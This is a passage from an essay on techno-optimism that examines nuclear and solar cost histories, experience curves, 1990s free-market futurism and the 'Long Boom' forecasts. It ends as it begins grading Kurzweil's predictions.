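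Much of the expected growth disappeared before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, so the accident and the rules that followed it cannot explain that part of the shortfall. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, by the end of September 1974 utilities had postponed 70 reactors that they had already ordered and cancelled nine. No American reactor ordered after 1973 had been completed by 1994. In 1979 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published a scenario based on official expectations from before the accident, with 340 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, 59% below the AEC's low figure from 1972.

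### Why reactors became more expensive

Many supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for its cost. If a regulator changes the safety rules during construction, engineers may have to redesign the plant and builders may have to redo finished work, while the owner pays interest on money already spent. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed stricter requirements, and owners took many working reactors out of service to make changes. Others blame the technology itself. A reactor is a very large and complicated machine assembled mostly on site, so a mistake or design change in one part can delay work on many others.

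*An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimated that the cost per kilowatt of French reactors more than tripled, after inflation, between the first and last generations. If unstable regulation were the whole problem, French costs should have stayed level or fallen, because regulation there was stable and the public had little power to stop construction. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered reactors in standard series and managed the building itself. Its 58 reactors supplied nearly 80% of the country's electricity in 2000. They took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in a sample of American reactors.

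Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, gives these averages for each series, in 1998 francs:

| Series | Reactors | Months to build | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rising costs. The French moved to larger reactors, replaced American components with their own, and then introduced a new French design, the N4, which benefited little from earlier experience. He thinks safety improvements had only a small effect because they were never the main reason for the changes. Design changes explain the N4's costs well but explain less of the early increase. The first three series used essentially the same 900-megawatt design and took about the same time to build,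 yet their cost rose by a third.

Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from annual spending and construction dates. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, later published lower figures in *The Costs of the Nuclear Power Sector* (2012). It reported that construction cost about €1.07 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, the first of these plants, and €2.06 million at Chooz, the first with N4 reactors, both in 2010 euros. The last plant, Civaux, cost €1.37 million per megawatt. By these figures, costs at most doubled. Other economists have found that builders learned from repeating the same French model, even though each new model tended to cost more.

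Construction costs also varied a lot between countries. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. The paper concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Lovering and Nordhaus worked with the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, whose *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls the opposite view "an extraordinary claim" because people seldom get worse at a task by practising it.

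Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that the study chose its data selectively and included early demonstration reactors that made the trends misleading. They also objected to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a plant as if it were built in one night. If a company borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly, interest adds roughly 50% to the cost of a plant that takes ten years and less than 25% to one that takes five. Overnight cost is still a reasonable measure of whether engineers and builders became more efficient, but it understates what delays cost the buyer. The South Korean figures are also harder to check because they came from the country's own nuclear industry.

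*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down American nuclear construction costs by component. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of this. But regulation can also raise soft costs, because supervisors and engineers have to document compliance. These results therefore do not fully separate the effect of regulation from other causes.

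The evidence best supports a mix of causes. Changing rules probably made American reactors unnecessarily expensive, but costs also rose in France, where the rules were more stable. South Korea's experience suggests that complex reactors need not become more expensive if a country keeps building the same design. The history of nuclear power therefore only partly supports opponents of AI regulation who cite it as a warning.

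Nuclear power was not a failure in France, despite rising construction costs. Grubler found that operating costs stayed flat and that the average cost of electricity was attractive. But French state planners, like private utilities, overestimated demand. In 1973 an official commission projected demand of 750 terawatt-hours for 2000, but the actual figure was 430.

### The experience curve

French planners expected each series of reactors to get cheaper as builders gained experience. The usual formula for this is the experience curve:

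cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^−*b*

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units ever made, and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936, and the formula is often called Wright's law.

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^−*b*. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^−*b* = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings, producers have made 1,024 times as many units, and the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting value. Early doublings come quickly because they require few units. Going from one unit to two takes one more unit, while going from 512 to 1,024 takes 512 more for the same percentage reduction.

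Building 58 reactors took France through almost six doublings of the number built. If each doubling had cut costs by 20%, the last reactor would have cost about 27% as much as the first. If it instead cost twice as much as the first, costs rose by about 13% per doubling. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, calls this "negative learning by doing". The formula can describe it with a negative *b*, but nobody could have known the sign of *b* before the French started building.

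### Solar power

Solar panel prices have closely followed a learning curve. According to Our World in Data, they fell by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Factories make panels in huge numbers, so producers get many chances to improve the process, and a bad batch costs far less than a badly built reactor.

Many modellers nevertheless expected progress to slow down. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year. At that rate, the cost after ten years is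 about 20% of the original, compared with 77% at the average projected rate.

Way and colleagues criticise two common assumptions in these models, a minimum cost for the technology and a limit on how fast people could install it. Costs fell below the assumed minimums, though both assumptions may have seemed cautious. The assumptions also reinforced each other. If a modeller limits solar installation, the experience curve gives a smaller fall in cost, and the higher cost then makes slow installation look reasonable.

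The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake about deployment. The main scenario in its *World Energy Outlook* for 2010 put the world's solar capacity at about 180 GW in 2024. The world reached that level around the beginning of 2015 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2024. The agency says its scenarios explore what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts, and governments did introduce new policies. That is a fair defence of one edition, but a weaker defence of repeated errors in the same direction.

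According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from $0.417 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $0.043 in 2024, counting construction and operation over the plant's life. The 2024 figure was slightly higher than that of 2023. Ember, an energy think tank, counted 380 GW of new solar capacity in the first half of 2025, 64% more than in the same months of 2024.

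These costs do not include the grid, or the batteries or other power stations needed to supply customers after dark. Customers still have to pay for those, even though sunlight is free and very cheap panels can make electricity almost worthless at noon. The Cleveland executive's objection to Strauss therefore applies to solar power too.

Government support, as well as markets, made solar panels cheap. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet credits much of the fall in price to American research, Japanese and German subsidies, and Chinese manufacturers who expanded to meet the resulting demand. German households paid for expensive panels whose main benefit was to make later panels cheaper for everyone else. Economists would call this benefit to others a positive externality, and private buyers had little reason to pay for it.

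### How well experience curves forecast

Solar power could be a lucky case, so the formula needs a test on many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested six formulas on data for 62 technologies. It fitted each formula to the data available up to a past year, then compared the forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as good.

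The two formulas perform so similarly because production often grows exponentially. If output doubles every three years and cost falls by 20% with each doubling, cost also falls by 20% every three years. Researchers then can't tell from the data whether production made the technology cheaper or whether research would have done so anyway. Falling costs also increase production, because people buy more when prices are lower. Subsidising production to speed up progress works well if experience reduces cost, but much less well if cost depends mainly on time.

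Nagy and colleagues measured error by comparing the logarithms of forecast and actual costs. The square root of that error typically grew by 2.5% for each additional year, so the error itself grew faster than in proportion to the length of the forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide a forecast's range should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it follows an average trend but also moves up or down unpredictably each year. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error after *t* years is

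*K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*),

where *K* is the size of the typical yearly disturbance and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future disturbances. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, and it becomes more important in long forecasts.

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by 0.10 a year for 33 years, with a typical disturbance of 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure will be between 21% and 63%. We can therefore expect a large fall in cost, but the range is too wide to predict a particular price. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for disturbances that persist from one year to the next, which widens the range further.

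They tested the method on 53 technologies and found that it described the errors well. But they had kept only technologies whose costs showed a statistically significant improvement. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about whether an established decline will continue than about whether a new technology will begin one. Strauss had no record of commercial reactor costs in 1954, and even the AEC's forecasters in 1972 had few completed plants to learn from. By 2010, solar modellers had data on more than thirty years of falling prices and still assumed that the decline would slow sharply.

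### Keary's objection to climate models

In *The New Prometheans* (2016), Michael Keary objects that models of how to limit climate change assume smooth technical progress. If he is right, policymakers may rely on inventions that arrive late or cost too much, and put off changes they could make now. In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher lists Keary among the critics who regard techno-optimism as irrational.

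The nuclear record supports Keary. French planners had a standard design, strong political backing and plenty of orders, but costs did not fall as they expected. A climate model built on the assumption that reactor costs would fall steadily with experience would have underestimated the cost of a low-carbon electricity system.

Progress in solar power was not smooth either. Panel prices stopped falling for several years in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers ran short of purified silicon, and then dropped sharply. The models assumed steady progress of 2.6% a year, which made solar power look several times more expensive than it became. Keary's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a single steady rate, but not to assume that the true rate will be lower.

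Modellers can respond by using a range of possible costs for each technology, as Way and colleagues do. They can also let buyers switch to whichever technology becomes cheap, so that disappointing reactors matter less if solar panels do better than expected. Switching only works where one technology can replace another. A country that needs power on winter nights cannot replace expensive reactors with cheap panels unless it also has affordable storage, long-distance transmission or another source of power.

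## Free-market futurism in the 1990s and the Long Boom forecast

Many techno-optimists give markets most of the credit for technological progress, although solar panels became cheap through both subsidies and private manufacturing. In the 1990s a group of mostly American writers applied the same view of markets to computers and the internet. Their best-known forecast is "The Long Boom", the cover story of the technology magazine *Wired* in July 1997. The economic ideas behind such writing were already about fifty years old.

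### Hayek and Schumpeter

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asks how a society can use knowledge that nobody has in full. If one planner knew every resource, every technique and everybody's wants, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But a lot of useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Planners can't collect these facts through statistics, because statisticians produce totals by ignoring differences in place and quality that may matter for a particular decision.

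Hayek's example is tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Tin users then economise without needing to know which happened. Makers of substitutes expand, which affects the substitutes for those substitutes, and so on. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although only a handful may know the cause. Simon's account of copper also begins with a price rise. Hayek doesn't claim the adjustment is perfect, and he thinks it works less well when prices are rigid.

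Free-market optimists extend this argument to inventions. Nobody can know in advance which ones will be useful, so a society should let many people try their ideas and let customers choose. That is a reasonable extension, but Hayek's paper is mainly about using existing resources. He concedes that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. He was also arguing against central planning of a whole economy, whereas a government can test medicines or tax pollution without knowing details such as which ships have spare room.

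In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter described how new products and methods keep destroying old industries, a process he called creative destruction. A firm that invents something valuable can charge high prices until another firm replaces it, and firms fund inventions in the hope of those profits. Some of Schumpeter's views were inconvenient for free-market optimists, because he thought that large firms with temporary monopolies were often good innovators and expected socialism to replace capitalism in the end.

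### The Extropians and the "Magna Carta"

The Extropians were a small movement that formed in California around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence. In the early 1990s More's list of Extropian principles included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", Hayek's term for order that arises from many separate decisions without a central plan.

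Extropians discussed private digital money, and the economist Robin Hanson proposed markets in which people would bet on scientific questions. If a contract that pays $1 if a technology exists by a given date trades at 30 cents, the traders together put the chance at roughly 30%, and anyone who knows better can make money by trading against them. This applies Hayek's idea about tin prices to forecasts. In a 1998 version of the Extropian principles, More replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that asks optimists to accept much less economic theory.

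A more influential statement came from the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank. *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) divided history into three waves, based on farming, industry and knowledge. It said the complexity of the third wave was "too great for any centrally planned bureaucracy to manage".

Dyson and colleagues based their economic argument on Schumpeter. In static competition, firms sell similar products at the lowest price they can, which might produce faster horses. In dynamic competition, firms replace one another's products altogether, which produces the car. Their main example was computing, where IBM had more than half of the world market in 1980, mostly in mainframes, the large machines that companies and governments used. Dozens of start-ups then built an industry around personal computers,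 and American firms came to lead it. Dyson and colleagues credited this to a market that moved too fast for the government to control.

The free-market manifesto "Cyberspace and the American Dream" predicted that government would shrink, perhaps by half or more, and called for telecommunications to be deregulated. But the manifesto also relied on a capable state to define property rights in cyberspace, rewrite the tax rules for equipment that soon becomes obsolete, and use antitrust law against new monopolies. It said the transition to the knowledge age would need "a level of government activity not seen since the New Deal".

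Dyson and colleagues wrongly claimed in the manifesto that cheap knowledge destroys economies of scale, the cost advantages of being large. They also quoted a passage explaining that people can copy information at almost no cost, but this often makes those advantages larger. If a program costs $100 million to write and nothing to copy, it costs $100 per user with a million users and 10 cents per user with a billion. People also prefer to join networks their friends already use. New firms did displace many old ones, as the manifesto predicted, but some of the winners grew much larger than IBM had been.

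### The Californian Ideology

The best-known criticism of this outlook is "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster. The title is their name for the outlook, which they described as a mixture of 1960s hippie counterculture and free-market economics. Followers of both expected computers to set people free, so the ideology's supporters could feel rebellious while arguing for lower taxes and less regulation. In a new introduction to *The Internet Revolution* (2015), which reprints the essay, Barbrook says they were also attacking the idea that media technologies, rather than people, make history.

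The most important factual point in *The Californian Ideology* is that public money helped build the internet. *Wired*'s writers credited heroic entrepreneurs, but public, private and community efforts had all contributed. In a passage that appears in Barcan's notes, the paper says that public funding had "an enormously beneficial" effect that went unacknowledged. The history supports this. The US Defense Department paid for the first version of the network from the late 1960s, and the National Science Foundation later ran its main American backbone. Programmers at a public university in Illinois wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. One of them, Marc Andreessen, published a manifesto in 2023 that draws on Hayek.

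Barbrook's favourite counterexample was Minitel, the French computer network. The nationalised telephone company gave away the terminals, and in the 1980s ordinary people in France were already using them to chat, shop and argue about politics. He blamed Britain's slower start on British Telecom, which the government privatised in 1984 and which preferred to build fast connections for London's banks.

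Louis Rossetto, *Wired*'s editor, replied that the two were offering nineteenth-century remedies, and blamed Europe's lag in computing on high taxes and state telephone monopolies. Dyson and colleagues had already argued, along similar lines, that personal computers had spread widely in the United States without any subsidy or plan for access, and that computer networks had grown quickly there because regulators mostly left them alone.

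Each side was right about a different stage of the internet's development. Public agencies paid for research that had no obvious customers, while private firms competed to turn the results into products that people wanted. Companies might eventually have built an open network without public funding, as a libertarian could argue, but the main commercial services of the 1980s, such as CompuServe, were closed systems. The evidence from Minitel is also inconclusive. The French state used it to bring people online a decade early, but the more open internet overtook the network, which closed in 2012.

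Barbrook and Cameron were also right to doubt that the internet would stay decentralised. *Wired*'s supporters had imagined an electronic marketplace of independent traders. *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, a later academic reassessment, concludes that the internet turned into a surveillance economy and platform capitalism, in which a few companies own the places where other people trade and talk.

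### What "The Long Boom" predicted

Peter Schwartz, a futurist, and Peter Leyden, an editor at *Wired*, wrote their 1997 article "The Long Boom" as a history of the years from 1980 to 2020. The cover promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world". According to Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021), they expected this to come from new technology, especially the internet, combined with growing openness between countries. Like free-market economists of the time, they advised governments to deregulate, privatise, welcome foreign investment and cut their deficits.

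Schwartz and Leyden later expanded the article into a book with Joel Hyatt, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom* quotes its forecast of sustainable growth of 4% to 6% a year. The publisher's description of Schwartz, Leyden and Hyatt's *The Long Boom* (2001) says the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6% a year. World output actually grew by about 3% a year between 1997 and 2019, or about 3.7% on a measure that adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. American growth averaged about 2.4%. Over those twenty-two years, an economy grows 1.9-fold at 3% a year, 2.4-fold at 4% and 3.6-fold at 6%.

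The forecasts about computing were much better. Dunn (2022) notes in the *New Statesman* article *The end of the Long Boom* that Schwartz and Leyden expected a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, and Intel reached that number five years earlier. They thought videophones would catch on around 2005, and Skype introduced video calls within about a year of then.

*The Long Boom* was less accurate outside computing. It predicted that by 2010 hydrogen would power cars that could go thousands of miles without refuelling. According to *So how did these predictions for 2020 work out* (2020), Americans bought only 2,300 hydrogen cars in 2018, less than 1% of the number of electric ones. It also predicted that people would land on Mars by 2020, which nobody has done. Dunn says it predicted that electric cars would end the oil age in 2008, the year oil reached a record price. A passage in Karpf's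 *The Curse of the Long Boom* gives a different version, in which fossil fuels last until the middle of the century in a "clean" form. Neither version was close, as the world burned far more oil in 2019 than in 1997 and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half.

The political forecasts were the weakest, though a few were partly right. Schwartz and Leyden expected tax revenue to eliminate the American deficit by about 2000. The federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001 but has run deficits ever since. They also expected Russia to have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005 and saw little reason to fear that it would turn back. Its economy was growing fast by then, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Contrary to their forecasts, growth did not make China democratic, and Britain never adopted the euro and left the European Union in 2020.

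They also predicted that China's economy would be the world's largest by 2020, roughly level with America's. The Canberra Times' *20 predictions for 2020* calls this close, because China was second in 2019. In 2020 China's economy was about 70% the size of America's at market exchange rates, but it was already larger when adjusted for local prices.

Leyden thinks the main story came true. In an essay that Karpf quotes, he points out that internet users increased from 25 million to 4 billion, that China lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty, and that the Dow Jones share index rose from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 in 2020. Worldwide, the share of people in extreme poverty fell by more than half between 1997 and 2019, a much better result than most critics of the article acknowledge. It is less clear that this decline supports the article's economics, since China opened its economy to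 trade but kept a large state sector and control over its banks.

Share prices are weaker evidence of prosperity. Dunn attributes their long rise after 2009 largely to central banks, which made borrowing very cheap and created more than $10 trillion. He writes that productivity growth in Britain slowed and real wages stagnated over the same period.

### The ten listed ways to fail

Schwartz and Leyden also listed ten developments that could cut the boom short. The list has since become more famous than the article, because many readers think it came true. Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, counts seven of the ten, and Leyden says all ten appeared in some form. The wording of the list supports a lower count. This is how each item had turned out by 2022, when the promised twenty-five years were over:

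| Listed failure | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| China and the US enter a new Cold War, close to a hot one | Partly: a trade war and growing military rivalry |
| New technologies fail to raise productivity as expected | Partly: American productivity grew fast until about 2004, then slowly |
| Russia becomes a mafia-run kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Yes |
| European integration halts and the EU breaks down | Mostly no: Britain left, but thirteen countries had joined |
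| Climate change disrupts food supplies, with price rises and famines | Partly: the climate warmed and food prices jumped, for several reasons |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Partly: terrorism did after 2001, but trade kept growing |
| Pollution causes a cancer epidemic that overwhelms health systems | No |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives to oil fail to appear | Partly: oil prices soared, but solar power became cheap |
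| A plague kills more than 200 million people | Partly: COVID-19 killed about 15 million in its first two years |
| A cultural backlash stops progress dead | Partly: there was a backlash, but progress continued |

If most of the failures occurred, they should have ended the boom, but Leyden says they did not. If only one or two occurred as described, they cannot excuse all of the article's wrong forecasts.

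The list of ten possible failures should probably also have made Schwartz and Leyden less confident. If each failure had an independent 10% chance of happening within twenty-five years, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. The failures are not really independent, since a war could also raise energy prices, and this makes it somewhat more likely that none would occur. But several seemed more than 10% likely even in 1997.

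Schwartz and Leyden called their article a scenario, "one possible future". Karpf, who teaches the article in a university course, replies that such a scenario is just a prediction with "built-in plausible deniability". He objects that they barely discuss the ten dangers or how to avoid them, and that their optimism distracted readers from practical choices about tax and inequality. Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) reports that Schwartz defends this kind of writing because people find it much easier to imagine how things go wrong than how they go right. That is a good reason to write hopeful scenarios, but not to think them likely. Leyden has since predicted a "Long Boom Squared" from 2025 to 2050, with a new list of things that could spoil it.

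### Bubbles as a source of useful technology

"The Long Boom" appeared during the dot-com bubble, when investors were paying very high prices for internet companies. The Nasdaq, a US stock index with many technology companies, fell by almost four-fifths between March 2000 and October 2002. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber nevertheless argue in *Boom* (2024) that some bubbles are good for technology.

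New technologies often need several investments at once. Few people want to start a video website while connections are slow, or pay for fast connections while there is little to watch. In a bubble, shared overconfidence leads people to make both investments at the same time. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Many went bankrupt, but later companies could use the fibre cheaply. Shareholders lost money on something that benefited others, much as German households did when they bought expensive solar panels.

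If Hobart and Huber are right, an article like "The Long Boom" can do some good even if its forecasts are false, because it encourages people to invest. But that would also give anyone writing such an article a reason to exaggerate, so readers should trust its forecasts less.

Bubbles can also waste a lot of money. The American housing bubble led to the financial crisis of 2008 and left little useful technology behind. Hobart and Huber defend only bubbles in which investors expect a very different future, not those in which they expect the present to continue. This would exclude housing, but investors can also be wrong about a very different future, and useful bubbles are easier to identify afterwards. Their examples of productive excess also include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme. Governments paid for both, so markets are not the only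 way to get many people to commit to an uncertain technology at once.

### How societies choose technologies

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher agrees with the objection that technology alone cannot justify optimism, because machines do not invent themselves and people can use many of them for good or ill. He calls this the insufficiency critique. He thinks a society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into real things, and he doubts that any existing method of selection is reliable.

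Markets select profitable ideas, which aren't always good ones. Cigarettes made a lot of money, but new antibiotics often lose money because doctors sensibly keep them in reserve. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year. Other institutions have their own weaknesses. Democracies select what a majority prefers, scientists select what other experts can test and accept, and regulators select what fits their rules. Danaher concludes that a plausible techno-optimism depends on the right mix of institutions and machines. Even well-known optimists rarely credit machines alone. Matt Ridley and Andrew McAfee emphasise markets, for example, and Steven Pinker adds science, Enlightenment reason and liberal democracy.

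The work that won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics also supports a mixed explanation of growth. The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the prize for explaining how growth became continuous. Before the Industrial Revolution, people often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so they could improve it only so far. Growth lasted once scientific explanations and practical skill began to improve each other, in societies that were open to new ideas. Markets helped, but so did scientific societies, skilled craftsmen and political tolerance.

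Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of creative destruction, which they published in 1992. In a simple version, a firm with the best product earns a profit of *π* a year until a rival invents something better. If there are *n* researchers, each producing innovations at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the interest rate is *r*, the innovation is worth

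*V* = *π* / (*r* + *λn*).

If an innovation earns $10 million a year in profit, the interest rate is 5%, and a better product arrives once every ten years on average (*λn* = 0.1), the innovation is worth about $67 million. It would be worth $200 million if no rival could ever replace it. The prospect of profit encourages research, but the risk of being replaced weakens that incentive. If each innovation multiplies productivity by *γ*, average growth is *λn* × ln *γ*, so an improvement of 20% every ten years gives growth of about 1.8% a year.

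In this model, a free market may produce too little research or too much. Later inventors build on an innovation without paying for everything they learn from it, so firms may do too little. But firms may also do too much, because part of a new firm's profit is taken from the old one and is no gain to society. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers used in the model. Many economists think research benefits others so much that governments should subsidise it.

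### Who gained from past technologies

Even if markets produce plenty of new technology, the gains may go to only a few people. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, argue that medieval improvements in farming mostly enriched landowners and the Church. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made the American South much richer and slavery there more widespread.

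The early Industrial Revolution is the most important case, because optimists also rely on it. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Workers eventually gained, as optimists say, but someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before wages caught up.

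Acemoglu and Johnson think wages rise with productivity only when new technology makes workers more useful to employers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. A machine that replaces a weaver at slightly lower cost meets neither condition. Railways created new jobs for drivers, engineers and clerks. Unions and wider voting rights later strengthened workers' position.

An optimist can reply that Britain's population was growing very fast, so wages might have fallen without the new machines. Economic historians also disagree about how slowly wages grew. These are good objections to blaming technology for the stagnation, but they are much weaker evidence that markets share the gains quickly.

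### Optimists who rely on the state

In *Abundance* (2025), the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that the United States has too little housing, clean energy and public transport because it has made them too hard to build. They mostly blame rules supported by their own side, liberals. Zoning laws limit new housing, and environmental reviews can delay even projects that would reduce pollution. California voters approved money for a high-speed railway in 2008, but no train had run on it by the time the book appeared.

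Free-market optimists would agree with much of this, but Klein and Thompson want the government to do more once the obstacles are gone. One of their models is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The government supported several vaccines, paid companies to manufacture doses before it knew which vaccines worked, and promised to buy them. Companies developed and made most of the vaccines, but the government took on much of the financial risk. Some critics on the left reply that Klein and Thompson underestimate how corporate power also keeps goods scarce and expensive. Both explanations can be true, and their importance probably differs between housing, medicine and energy.

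Aaron Bastani, a British left-wing writer, goes much further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects automation, solar power, gene editing, lab-grown meat and asteroid mining to make many goods almost free. Companies would then struggle to make a profit unless they kept goods artificially scarce, for example through patents. Bastani wants the public to own more of the economy, basic services such as housing, transport, education and health care to be free, and local governments to buy from worker-owned businesses.

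Bastani's forecasts of when technologies will arrive are at least as bold as those of the Extropians, though his politics are nearly the opposite. They are also open to similar doubts. Solar panels did become very cheap, but no company has mined an asteroid commercially. Hayek's argument is also a problem for Bastani, because even if sunlight is free, panels and batteries need land, metals and skilled workers that have other uses. Somebody must decide whether the next tonne of lithium goes into a bus or a hospital's backup power supply. A public owner could use prices to decide, but then the economy would keep one of the market institutions that Hayek thought most important.

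## Kurzweil's predictions and the studies that score technology forecasts

People still disagree about whether "The Long Boom" came true, partly because Schwartz and Leyden did not write forecasts that anyone could grade. A gradable forecast needs a date, a measurable outcome, and a probability, as in "There is an 80% chance that new solar panels will sell for less than $0.30 a watt in 2025." "Solar power will become cheap" has none of these. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. If nobody can measure the outcome, the forecaster and her critics can both claim to be right. And if she gives no probability, readers can't tell whether a miss was a confident mistake or a risk she had allowed for.

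### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who is always certain and always wrong.

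Suppose an optimist makes ten claims, gives each a 90% chance, and six come true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and her score is the average, 0.33. Saying 50% every time, which requires no knowledge, would have earned her a better score of 0.25. She was right more often than not, but much too confident. Saying 60% each time would have scored 0.24, only slightly better, because she still could not tell which six claims would come true. Someone who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the other four would have scored 0.01.

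Forecasters can also score well by answering easy questions. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded the records of well-known futurists. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, and explained that Caplan mostly makes conservative predictions and takes bets against people who have made bad predictions. The fairest comparison is therefore between forecasters who answered the same questions.

Futurists seldom state probabilities, so most studies of their work report a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. Some forecasters at least give dates. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He first graded the list a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), and promised to do so every year. Brooks grades his own predictions, but readers can check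 his grades against the fixed dates he published.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early reading machines and speech recognition, is probably the techno-optimist with the best-known public record. He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies improve exponentially, whatever happens in politics or the economy. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains why he expects these trends to outlast any one invention. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they turned to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. He says the law does not apply to products such as razors but does apply to medicine, because biologists can now read genes and design treatments on computers.

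This resembles the rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, but Kurzweil expected the percentage to keep growing. Luu objects that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored how chips work. When he was writing, undergraduate courses already taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He counted 147 for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would probably come true within a year or two. He marked 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His supporters often quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86%.

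Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the future of AI, was not satisfied with the existing ratings and recruited volunteers to make new ones. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how nine of them graded 172 forecasts for 2009 from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through the volunteering website Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. Luu used a different list, compiled by Wikipedia's editors, which Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure.

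| Who graded | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
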